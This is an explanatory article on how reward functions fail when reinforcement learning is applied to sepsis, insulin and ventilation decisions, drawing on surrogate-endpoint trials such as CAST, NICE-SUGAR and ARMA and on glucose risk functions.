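# Reward design failures in reinforcement learning for clinical treatment decisions

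## How is a treatment decision turned into a reinforcement learning problem?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by maximising a reward, a number it receives after each decision. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to treatments that need repeated adjustment, such as insulin for diabetes, fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, and mechanical ventilation for failing lungs. In each case, someone has to write a formula for the reward that represents what is good for the patient. Anything the formula leaves out has no influence on what the program learns.

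An imaginary 70 kg woman with pneumonia has a mean arterial blood pressure that has fallen to 58 mmHg. She has sepsis: her body's disordered response to the infection is damaging her organs. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment as starting with at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram, about two litres for her. If her pressure still does not stay above 65 mmHg, doctors add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The right balance between the two is still debated. In this example, her doctors reset both doses every four hours.

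The *state* is her condition at the start of a four-hour window. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) described it with 48 numbers, including age, heart rate and laboratory results. The best-known sepsis system, the AI Clinician, used coarser states. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) sorted patients' measurements into 750 clusters and treated everyone in a cluster as being in the same state.

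Researchers have also built rewards from two of these measurements, the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score and lactate. The SOFA score adds up ratings of how badly six organ systems are failing, for a total between 0 (best) and 24 (worst). Lactate is a chemical in the blood that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, but also for other reasons.

The *action* is what she receives during the window. Most sepsis studies use a grid of 25 actions, five levels of fluid by five of vasopressor. The boundaries differ between studies. Over four hours, those that Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used come to the following:

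| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to 1,000 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

If she gets 1,200 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.1, her action is fluid level 3 with vasopressor level 2.

A *reward* follows each action. An intermediate reward comes during treatment, such as one point whenever lactate falls. A terminal reward comes once, at the end, such as +100 if the patient lives and −100 if the patient dies. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to a treatment. The doctors' pattern of decisions in the recorded data is also a policy, called the clinician policy.

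The program looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*. The return is the sum of rewards over one patient's treatment, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after decision $t$, $T$ is the last decision, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers pick to set how much later rewards count. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, numbered 0 to 17. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the value used in the AI Clinician, a reward of +100 for survival after the last decision contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84, to the return. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, it contributes less than 0.001, so a single point for a better lactate result after the first decision would count more than a thousand times as much as the survival reward.

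### The three clinical tasks

In sepsis, the program chooses doses of fluid and vasopressor, nearly always in four-hour steps. Sun and Tang list thirteen studies from 2017 to 2025 and trace the four-hour step to the AI Clinician. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" but defended it as a compromise between the data they had and the speed of the illness. The effects of treatment appear over very different timescales. A vasopressor acts almost at once, as Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, so a patient's blood pressure can crash, be treated and recover within one step. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues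 and harm organs later. Doctors may then have to remove it with diuretics, which *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* counts among the main treatments but the 25-action grid does not include. Whether the patient survives may not be clear for days or weeks.

Insulin dosing requires much more frequent decisions. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, and an "artificial pancreas" connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the program chooses a dose every five minutes. Too much insulin can quickly cause coma or death, while too little causes damage over years. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Gu, 2024) focuses on the difficulty that insulin's effect is delayed and prolonged. The current glucose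 reading does not show how much insulin is still active, which is one reason to include past doses in the state. Fox and colleagues included the last four hours of readings and doses.

Ventilation involves two decisions. The first is how to set the volume of each breath, the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths, and the share of oxygen in the gas. Blood oxygen responds to these settings within minutes, but the injury from a badly set ventilator builds up over days. The second decision is when to take the patient off the machine. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that chose both whether to keep the patient on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedative to give, for a total of eight possible actions. Its reward had terms for stable vital signs, for each extra hour on the machine, and for whether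 removing the breathing tube succeeded. How often such decisions come up depends largely on how researchers divide the hospital record into time steps.

### Simulators and hospital records

Insulin policies mostly learn in simulation, where an overdose harms no real patient, because a trusted simulator exists. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted the UVA/Padova model of type 1 diabetes in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin control programs, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The original population was 300 virtual patients, split evenly between adults, adolescents and children. Fox and colleagues used an open-source version with 30 virtual patients and tested their policies on more than 2.1 million simulated hours. Recent work such as *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* still uses the same model.

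Researchers studying sepsis and ventilation have no comparably accepted simulator, and they may not let a program experiment on critically ill patients. They therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from past records without trying new treatments. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 offline studies in healthcare and found that 45 had evaluated their policies only on historical data. Three had gone on to a prospective trial in people.

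Most of the records come from a few databases. MIMIC covers patients at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. MIMIC-III supplied the training data for the AI Clinician and for Raghu and colleagues. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers more than 300,000 people between 2008 and 2022, according to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians by Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026). The eICU database covers over 200,000 intensive care admissions at more than 200 institutions in 2014 and 2015. These records show only what happened after the treatments doctors chose, and doctors choose some treatments much more often than others. In the data behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, they gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time, so the 20 of 25 actions that include a vasopressor account for only the remaining 15%.

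### Sparse and dense rewards

The terminal reward seems the most faithful one for the woman with pneumonia, since she and her doctors want her to survive, but it is very hard to learn from. All 18 decisions share one reward. If she lives, that reward doesn't distinguish the vasopressor that rescued her at hour 8 from the surplus fluid that nearly killed her at hour 30. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A program can solve it only by comparing many patients whose treatments differed at some steps and not at others, and 25 possible actions at each of 18 steps allow about 10²⁵ courses of treatment. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with diabetes, where a program could receive a reward at every step for keeping glucose in range.

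Intermediate rewards can be much more frequent than rewards based only on death. For patients who monitor high blood pressure at home, *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) roughly estimates one rewarded event per hundred patient-years if only death counts, and 5 to 30 per patient-year if changes in blood-pressure control count as well. The gap is smaller in intensive care, where death is far more common and every record ends in an outcome within weeks, but designers still have a reason to use intermediate rewards. *medR* (2026), a study of automated reward design, considered an existing ventilation reward based on ventilator-free days, meaning days alive and off the machine within a fixed period. It found this reward too sparse for efficient training on its patients and used an intermediate reward instead.

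The drawback of an intermediate reward is that it stands in for something else. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician, with survival as its only reward, could not learn the basic relation between blood pressure and the drugs that raise it. Komorowski and colleagues answered that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improve short-term numbers have sometimes worsened long-term survival. Both points are fair, but the first favors intermediate rewards and the second favors rewarding survival, so many designs use both. Raghu and colleagues, for example, combined rewards based on SOFA and lactate with a larger terminal reward for survival.

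Mixing intermediate and final rewards does not remove the problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for reaching a halfway point makes the best-scoring policy stay there and never reach the real goal. The policy in this case can run indefinitely, unlike a hospital stay, so the result shows how the failure can happen but does not predict that it will happen in sepsis treatment. Dense rewards are sometimes the better choice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained language models to ask diagnostic questions, and giving credit for questions that reduced uncertainty produced better results than rewarding only the final answer. The best strength for that credit varied with the task.

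### Four ways a reward can fail

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. In a hospital, this happens when the program scores higher on one course of treatment but the patient does better on another. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts these errors into three types: the reward uses the wrong measure for a goal, gives the right goals the wrong relative importance, or covers too small a part of the world. Classifying errors in clinical rewards requires a version of each type and one additional type.

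A reward can measure the wrong quantity. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that a program rewarded only for blood pressure might reach its target by giving excessive doses of vasopressor, and do lasting harm. Blood pressure here is a surrogate, a measurement used in place of an outcome the patient would care about.

A reward can also include the right terms but weight them wrongly. Murray and colleagues examine OVISS, a 2025 study that trained a policy for when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. Its reward subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 for each reduction in the dose of norepinephrine, another vasopressor. Without discounting, these two terms add up to +1 for a patient who has 21 such reductions and then dies.

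**The wrong time horizon** can result from when the reward stops counting outcomes or from how steeply the discount factor shrinks later rewards. The survival reward in *medR*'s comparisons depends on whether the patient leaves intensive care alive, while the AI Clinician's depends on whether the patient is alive at 90 days. If the woman with pneumonia moves to a ward on day six and dies in week five, her treatment gets +100 under the intensive care rule and −100 under the 90-day rule.

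The remaining failure is **credit given to the wrong action**. Riachi and colleagues describe a program that only decided which blood tests to order. Its reward included a penalty for rising organ failure (SOFA) scores. Ordering a test does not change organ failure, but sicker patients get more tests and their scores stay high, so the records make frequent testing look harmful for the patients who need it.

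Many bad policies have sound rewards. A practical test for a reward failure is whether a better reward would fix the fault with the same records and algorithm. Misplaced credit is the most borderline case, because unlimited data and unrestricted experimentation would eventually show which action caused which result. It still counts as a reward failure because the designer chooses which results to score against which decisions, and in the blood-test case could drop the SOFA term.

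Choices other than the reward can also harm a policy. Frost and colleagues built a simulated insulin task and kept the reward the same while they changed how they divided the training data into time slices. Every policy that learned from four-hour slices did worse than the policy that had generated the data. Slicing had confused the order of cause and effect. In real intensive care records, over 70% of insulin adjustments that shared a window with the preceding glucose reading appeared to come before it. The way patient states are defined can cause similar problems. When Gottesman and colleagues (2018) regrouped the same patients into 100 clusters from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.

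In the same 2018 paper, the sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores. Raghu and colleagues had seen something similar with a reward that penalised high scores, and Riachi and colleagues treat that penalty as part of the explanation. The penalty cannot explain the 2018 result, because the reward there counted only survival. Nearly all of the sickest patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The program had no untreated patients to compare them with, so it could not learn that doing nothing is worse.

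## What have trials shown about treating patients to a target number?

Doctors were treating patients to target numbers long before anyone wrote reward functions for treatment decisions. Blood glucose, lactate, blood pressure and blood oxygen all respond to treatment within minutes or hours, and patients with better numbers tend to survive more often. These properties also make the numbers attractive as intermediate rewards. Researchers have since run trials that randomly assigned patients to more or less aggressive control of a number. Each trial is also a rough test of using that number as a reward. A program rewarded for improving the number would choose the strategy from the arm where the number was better, and the death counts show whether more patients survived in that arm. The test is rough because a trial compares two or three strategies, while a program searches through a great many.

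### When a surrogate can stand in for an outcome

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them widely. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the two drugs with placebo in 1,498 patients. It admitted only people whose extra beats had already responded to drug treatment, so the drugs were almost certain to reduce them. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). A program rewarded for reducing extra beats would have put nearly all of these patients on the drugs.

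In 1989, the year CAST's investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid surrogate. With $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true outcome, they are:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate: $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$.
2. The treatment changes the outcome: $P(T \mid Z) \neq P(T)$.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated: $P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$.
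4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome: $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$.

The fourth criterion, the hard one to meet, is that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value must have the same chance of the outcome, which means that the treatment's whole effect acts through the surrogate. The criterion was not met in CAST, because patients with equally few abnormal heartbeats faced different risks depending on whether a drug had suppressed them. Even a randomised trial cannot fully settle whether the criterion holds, because patients reach the same surrogate value for different reasons, and an unmeasured difference between them can hide a failure or make one appear where there is none.

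CAST is also an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still does harm. In the simplest case, the effect on deaths has two parts:

$$\Delta_T = b\,\Delta_S + d$$

Here $\Delta_S$ is the change in the surrogate, $b$ is the number of deaths that each unit of that change causes or prevents, and $d$ is the treatment's effect on deaths by every other route. CAST measured only the total effect, but suppose for illustration that suppressing extra beats prevented one death per 100 patients, while the drugs caused six by provoking other, fatal rhythms. The total would be five additional deaths per 100, close to the 4.8 that CAST found. In 2013, the biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele described two other ways the paradox can arise. The surrogate and deaths may be correlated only because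 they share a cause, such as severe illness, in which case $b$ is zero. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in people for whom it matters little and worsen it in those for whom it matters most.

A reward based on the surrogate leaves out $d$. This is a bigger problem for a program than for a single drug trial, because Prentice's criteria apply to one treatment comparison at a time. Fluid and norepinephrine can raise blood pressure by the same amount but have different side effects, so a blood-pressure reward for the sepsis grid would need the fourth criterion to hold across all 25 actions. The program also tends to select whichever action moves the surrogate most, however it does so.

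### Glucose

In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, tested tight glucose control in 1,548 mostly surgical intensive care patients. Aiming for 80 to 110 mg/dL cut deaths in intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%. Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR* reports that the same centre failed to repeat the survival benefit in medical patients in 2006. The American Diabetes Association and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommended tight control anyway, "based largely on 1 trial", according to *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008).

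*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, which found the opposite. The trial assigned 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals to a glucose target of either 81 to 108 mg/dL or 180 mg/dL or less. Patients in the lower-target group received about 50 units of insulin a day, compared with 17 in the other group, and their glucose averaged 115 mg/dL, compared with 144. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the lower-target group and 24.9% of the other group had died, which is about one additional death for every 38 patients given the lower target.

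A program rewarded for bringing glucose close to normal would have copied the tight arm, including its threefold insulin dose. A reward based on time in range, the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, could have favoured either arm. Average glucose was well inside that range in both arms, but *Hypoglycemia and Risk of Death in Critically Ill Patients* (2012), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that glucose fell to between 41 and 70 mg/dL at least once in 74% of patients in the tight arm and 16% in the conventional arm. Which arm scored higher would depend on how long these lows lasted and whether the reward penalised them more than highs.

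Those episodes of low glucose (hypoglycaemia) are the obvious explanation for the extra deaths, but the investigators concluded in the 2012 analysis that their data could not prove hypoglycaemia was the cause. In that analysis, 23.5% of patients without hypoglycaemia died, compared with 28.5% of those with moderate episodes and 35.4% of those with severe ones (40 mg/dL or below). However, the link between severe episodes and death was strongest in patients who were not on insulin when their glucose dropped. Their low glucose may have been a sign that they were already dying.

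The TGC-fast trial of 2023 came closer to testing tight glucose control without the low blood sugar it can cause. Researchers in Belgium used a computer algorithm to set insulin doses in the tight-control arm and withheld early intravenous feeding from all 9,230 patients. Severe hypoglycaemia was rare in both arms, at 1.0% with tight control and 0.7% without. Deaths within 90 days were almost equal, at 10.5% and 10.1%. In this setting, a program targeting near-normal glucose would have had no measurable effect on survival, though severe kidney injury and one form of liver trouble seemed less common with tight control. Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024) pooled individual records from the randomised trials in *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* and found no group of patients who benefited from intensive control. The best target also depends on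 the outcome. Tanaka, Yatabe and colleagues compared 37 trials in *The optimal glycemic target in critically ill patients* and ranked 144 to 180 mg/dL best for mortality but 110 to 144 best for infection and kidney injury.

Outside intensive care, the usual surrogate is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months. Population studies had linked higher HbA1c to more heart attacks and strokes. The ACCORD trial enrolled more than 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (2008) compared the trial's intensive arm, which aimed for a normal HbA1c of less than 6.0%, with its standard arm, which aimed for 7.0 to 7.9%. As *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* recounts, the investigators stopped early, after 257 deaths in the intensive arm (5.0%) and 203 in the standard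 arm (4.0%), with about 5,100 people in each. A reward for lower HbA1c would have favoured the intensive arm and taught a program to keep adding drugs until the result was normal.

Hypoglycaemia does not explain the excess deaths in ACCORD well, since NEJM Journal Watch notes that few of the deaths were attributable to it. A 2010 analysis by Matthew Riddle and colleagues found that, within the intensive arm, people who reached a lower HbA1c died less often, and the excess deaths occurred among those whose average stayed above 7%. A program trained only on the intensive arm's records would have learned that lower values went with survival, but it could not have learned that the attempt to reach them had raised the death rate.

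### Lactate, venous oxygen and blood pressure in shock

For patients in septic shock, the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial (2019) compared lactate as a treatment target with a much simpler sign, capillary refill time, which is how long a fingertip takes to regain its colour after firm pressure. The researchers assigned 424 patients in five South American countries to eight hours of treatment that aimed either for a normal refill time or for lactate that was normal or falling by 20% every two hours. By day 28, 43.4% of the lactate group and 34.9% of the refill group had died. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06), so the trial does not prove that targeting lactate increases deaths. Doctors targeting lactate gave about 400 mL more fluid over the eight hours, which suggests that a program rewarded for falling lactate would also learn to give more fluid. More fluid cannot correct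 high lactate when poor circulation is not the cause.

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) compared treatment guided by capillary refill with usual care in about 1,500 patients, so it did not test lactate again. About 26.5% of patients in each group died by day 28. The refill group did better on a combined measure of death, time on organ support and time in hospital, mostly because patients came off organ support sooner. A program rewarded for quick capillary refill would therefore have made a reasonable choice, whereas a reward based only on survival would have barely distinguished the two treatments.

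An older target for shock is central venous oxygen saturation, the oxygen left in blood as it returns to the heart. In a 2001 trial of 263 patients at a Detroit hospital, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues assigned 130 to a protocol called early goal-directed therapy and 133 to standard treatment. The protocol used fluids, vasopressors, blood transfusions and the heart stimulant dobutamine to keep this saturation at 70% or more, along with targets for blood pressure and venous pressure. Hospital mortality was 30.5% under the protocol and 46.5% under standard treatment. Three larger trials then repeated the comparison:

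| Trial | Patients | Deaths counted at | Goal-directed arm | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS (US, 2014) | 1,341 | 60 days, in hospital | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE (mostly Australia and New Zealand, 2014) | 1,600 | 90 days | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe (England, 2015) | 1,260 | 90 days | 29.5% | 29.2% |

In a third arm of ProCESS, which used a simpler protocol, 18.2% of patients died. In ARISE, 15.4% of the goal-directed arm received dobutamine, compared with 2.6% under usual care, and about twice as many patients had transfusions. A program rewarded for venous saturation would have learned to use both treatments more often, without improving survival. The three trials do not show that Rivers and colleagues were wrong about their own patients. Usual care had improved since 2001, and many patients in the later trials already had a saturation near 70% when they enrolled, so the protocol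 had less to correct.

For blood pressure, the clearest failure came from 546C88, a drug that blocks the production of nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels. In a trial of 797 patients with septic shock, published in 2004, the drug raised blood pressure as intended, but 59% of the patients on it had died by day 28, against 49% on placebo. A reinforcement learning program that could give this drug and was rewarded for raising blood pressure would have used it freely.

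Ordinary vasopressors carry a milder version of the same risk. The 65 trial (2020) enrolled 2,600 people aged 65 or over in British intensive care units and set a target mean pressure of 60 to 65 mmHg for one arm. Pressure averaged about 67 mmHg in that arm and 73 under usual care, and the low-pressure arm needed roughly a third less vasopressor. Within 90 days, 41.0% of the low-pressure arm and 43.8% of the usual-care arm had died, a difference that chance could explain. An agent whose reward kept rising with pressure would have chosen usual care or an even higher pressure. The OPTPRESS trial (2025), in Japan, tested a higher target in about 500 older patients with septic shock. Within 90 days, 39.3% died at a target of 80 to 85 mmHg, against 28.6% at 65 to 70. An earlier French trial of the same two targets, SEPSISPAM (2014), found no significant difference in 28-day deaths among 776 patients,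 with 36.6% dying at the higher target and 34.0% at the lower. In that trial, patients with long-standing high blood pressure needed dialysis less often at the higher target, so the best target may differ between patients.

### Breath size and oxygen

The ARMA trial (2000) provides the most direct evidence against rewarding a ventilator policy for oxygen levels. It enrolled 861 people with acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and collapse in places. Doctors had traditionally used large breaths to keep blood oxygen and carbon dioxide near normal. The trial compared breaths of 12 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight with breaths of 6 mL. Oxygenation, measured as the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the gas, was better with large breaths on the first day (176 against 158) and still better on day three. But 39.8%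 of patients given large breaths died, against 31.0% of those given small ones. Large breaths open more of the lung but also overstretch it, and that injury takes days to show. A program rewarded for early oxygenation would have learned to give large breaths. A reward based on ventilator-free days would have favored small breaths, which averaged 12 such days against 10 for large breaths.

How much oxygen to put in the gas is a separate decision, and hospital records and trials disagree sharply about it. The discussion section of *Low versus high peripheral oxygen saturation directed oxygen therapy*, a randomised trial report, describes an analysis of more than 30,000 patients by van den Boom and colleagues. Patients who spent 80% of the time at an oxygen saturation of 94 to 98% had nearly half the risk of death of those who spent 40% of the time there. The data came from MIMIC and eICU, the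 databases that offline reinforcement learning relies on. A program rewarded for time in that range would have appeared to save a great many lives. The more likely explanation for the difference in deaths is that failing lungs make it hard to stay in the range.

The difference nearly disappears when trials assign oxygen targets at random. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy during Mechanical Ventilation in the ICU* reports that the ICU-ROX trial found no significant effect on ventilator-free days or deaths. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Vanderbilt study finds that the most common oxygen saturation targets* (2022) describes the PILOT trial, which compared targets of 90, 94 and 98%. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports on UK-ROX, the largest completed comparison with published results, which tested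 a target of 90% against usual care in 97 British intensive care units. The LOGICAL trial, published in June 2026, covered patients who were still unresponsive after a cardiac arrest.

| Trial | Patients | Deaths counted at | Lower-oxygen arm | Higher-oxygen or usual-care arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU-ROX | 1,000 | 180 days | 35.7% | 34.5% |
| PILOT (90% and 98% targets) | about 2,500 in all three arms | 28 days, in hospital | 34.8% | 33.2% |
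| UK-ROX | 16,500 | 90 days | 35.4% | 34.9% |
| LOGICAL | 1,840 | 180 days | 52.0% | 50.3% |

In UK-ROX, neither lower-oxygen treatment nor usual care had a detectable survival advantage, but a reward based on oxygen saturation could have favored either one. Patients in the lower-oxygen arm spent an average of 63 hours at a saturation of 88 to 92%, compared with 27 hours in the usual-care arm. With one point for each hour in that band, a program would have scored the lower-oxygen arm more than twice as high. With one point for each hour above the band, it would have learned the opposite policy. The main outcome in LOGICAL, survival without severe disability at six months, was closer to what patients care about. *Conservative Oxygen for Unresponsive Patients after Cardiac Arrest*, by Hodgson, Mackle and colleagues, reports this outcome in 38.2% of the lower-oxygen arm and 39.7% of the higher-oxygen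 arm. The Bottom Line's *LOGICAL* describes the difference in oxygen levels between the arms as modest, so the trial cannot rule out an effect from a larger difference.

LOGICAL is part of Mega-ROX, a trial that compares lower and higher oxygen in ventilated patients, with deaths in hospital as the main outcome. Mega-ROX has recruited 40,000 people in 14 countries, according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, which leads it. The overall result is still to come.

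### Where the numbers do hold

None of these trials shows that the numbers are unimportant. Nobody could ethically assign patients to dangerously low oxygen, and Skrifvars and Aneman (2025), in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*, treat the harm of severe, sudden oxygen shortage as well known even though no randomised trial has tested supplemental oxygen for it. Patients in UK-ROX had little exposure to such low levels, spending only two or three hours on average below 88% oxygen saturation. Extremely low glucose can also kill, though it is unclear what share of the NICE-SUGAR deaths it explains.

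Too much oxygen is probably also harmful. *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, a review of the case for individual oxygen targets, describes HYPERS2S, a trial in which half of the 442 patients with septic shock received pure oxygen for 24 hours. The researchers stopped the trial early because that group had more serious adverse events and more deaths, although the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Paul Young, who co-led LOGICAL, says in MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest* that avoiding mild excess oxygen is unnecessary but that avoiding both low oxygen and extreme excess "remains reasonable".

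The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (1993) also found benefits from lowering glucose in type 1 diabetes, the disease for which researchers design most insulin-dosing programs. It followed 1,441 people for an average of six and a half years. Intensive insulin treatment lowered HbA1c to about 7%, compared with 9% under conventional treatment, and cut the risk of developing diabetic eye disease by 76%. It also tripled the rate of severe hypoglycaemia. Twenty-seven years after the trial began, slightly fewer people in the intensively treated group had died. HbA1c was a good surrogate for these people over decades but a poor one for the older people with type 2 diabetes and heart disease in ACCORD, so a glucose reward that suits one group may not suit another.

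For oxygen, too, an average result near zero could hide benefit to some patients and harm to others. The Mega-ROX investigators expected lower oxygen to reduce deaths overall but higher oxygen to reduce them in sepsis and some brain injuries, according to ANZICS, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society. UK-ROX found no significant difference in effect between its 5,443 patients with sepsis and the rest, which offers little support for such a split so far. Young's team now plans to train a machine-learning model on the Mega-ROX data to estimate which oxygen level suits each patient. Mega-ROX assigned oxygen strategies at random, so severity of illness did not determine which patients were assigned to more oxygen. A further trial of more than 24,000 patients, REVOLUTION, will then test whether doctors who use the model save more lives, according to the Health Research Council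 of New Zealand's *Major NZ-led clinical trial to test AI-guided treatment of critically ill patients*.

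## What goes wrong when insulin dosing is rewarded for glucose readings?

Glucose rewards have gone wrong even though glucose in type 1 diabetes is perhaps the best candidate for a reward among the numbers in those trials. Lowering it protected people's eyes in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, and a sensor can report it every five minutes. A trusted simulator also lets researchers watch a policy fail without hurting anyone, which makes it fairly easy to trace how these rewards go wrong.

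### The closed loop

An artificial pancreas is a closed loop, because each dose of insulin changes the sensor readings that determine the next dose. Some simpler pumps can stop insulin when glucose is low or about to be. *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas, notes that a closed loop can also give more than the preset amount. A bad reward can therefore lead to an overdose.

Patek, Breton and colleagues point out that a glucose reading 40 mg/dL below 110 is a significant risk, while one 40 above it is no great concern. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, add that meals disturb glucose quickly and that the controller can act in only one direction. Because it can give insulin but can't take it back, *A closed-loop artificial pancreas based on risk management* (2011) argues for more caution whenever the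 controller is uncertain.

The UVA/Padova simulator models a patient with equations that track 13 quantities, including glucose in the stomach, blood and tissues, and insulin under the skin and in the liver. At each step, it takes in the insulin dose and any food and calculates the next glucose reading. Fox and colleagues gave their virtual patients up to six meals and snacks a day, varying the times and amounts. In the main version of the task, the program was not told about meals and had to infer them from the rise in glucose.

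### The Magni risk function

The reward in that study is minus the Magni risk function, which turns a glucose reading into a penalty. It comes from a simulated trial of a different kind of controller, one that forecasts glucose and picks the doses that keep the forecast near a target. Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, needed a way to score that controller. They took an older risk scale and changed its coefficients "to better suit control performance results", so the curve was not fitted to rates of death or complications. For a reading of $b$ mg/dL, it is:

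$$\text{risk}(b) = 10\,\Bigl[3.5506\,\bigl((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

The natural logarithm of a reading of 70 is 4.248, which becomes 3.348 when raised to the power 0.8353. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.445, multiplying by 3.5506 gives −1.581, and ten times the square of that is 25.0. The constants satisfy the two conditions that Magni and colleagues set: the penalty is 25 at both 70 and 280, and it is the same at 50 as at 400. The curve is lowest at a reading of about 139.

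The older scale, by Boris Kovatchev, has the same form but different constants (1.509, 1.084 and 5.381, according to *Diabetes Technology*). Its zero is at 112.5 mg/dL, and it treats 70 as exactly as risky as 180, a match that *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* also gives. Working both functions through for six readings gives:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Magni risk | Kovatchev risk | In range (70 to 180)? |
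|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.3 | 22.5 | no |
| 70 | 25.0 | 7.8 | yes |
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.5 | yes |
| 140 | 0.0 | 1.7 | yes |
| 180 | 3.5 | 7.7 | yes |
| 250 | 17.6 | 22.4 | no |

Under time in range, a glucose reading of 70 mg/dL is a success and a reading of 250 is a failure. The Kovatchev function also scores 70 as better, giving 250 nearly three times the penalty, but the Magni function scores 250 as better. A program choosing between holding a patient at 70 and at 250 would therefore choose differently depending on which of these accepted measures its designers had picked. The Magni function also penalizes 100 more than 180, although a healthy person's fasting glucose is below 100.

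There is a reasonable case for that preference, since a patient at 70 is one small mistake away from a dangerous low and the controller can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in range and distance from a target, and found that the Magni reward led to less hypoglycaemia. But *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) compared several candidate rewards by their totals over recorded patient-days, and the Magni function was among those that tracked time in range and time below range least closely. Programs rewarded directly for time in range sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. A yes-or-no reward gives zero at both 400 and 200, so lowering glucose from one to the other earns nothing.

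Magni's team, which introduced the curve in 2007, used different constants in a 2008 conference paper, *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*. The 2008 version has its minimum at a reading of about 126 and gives a reading of 190 a penalty of 10, compared with 5 on the 2007 curve.

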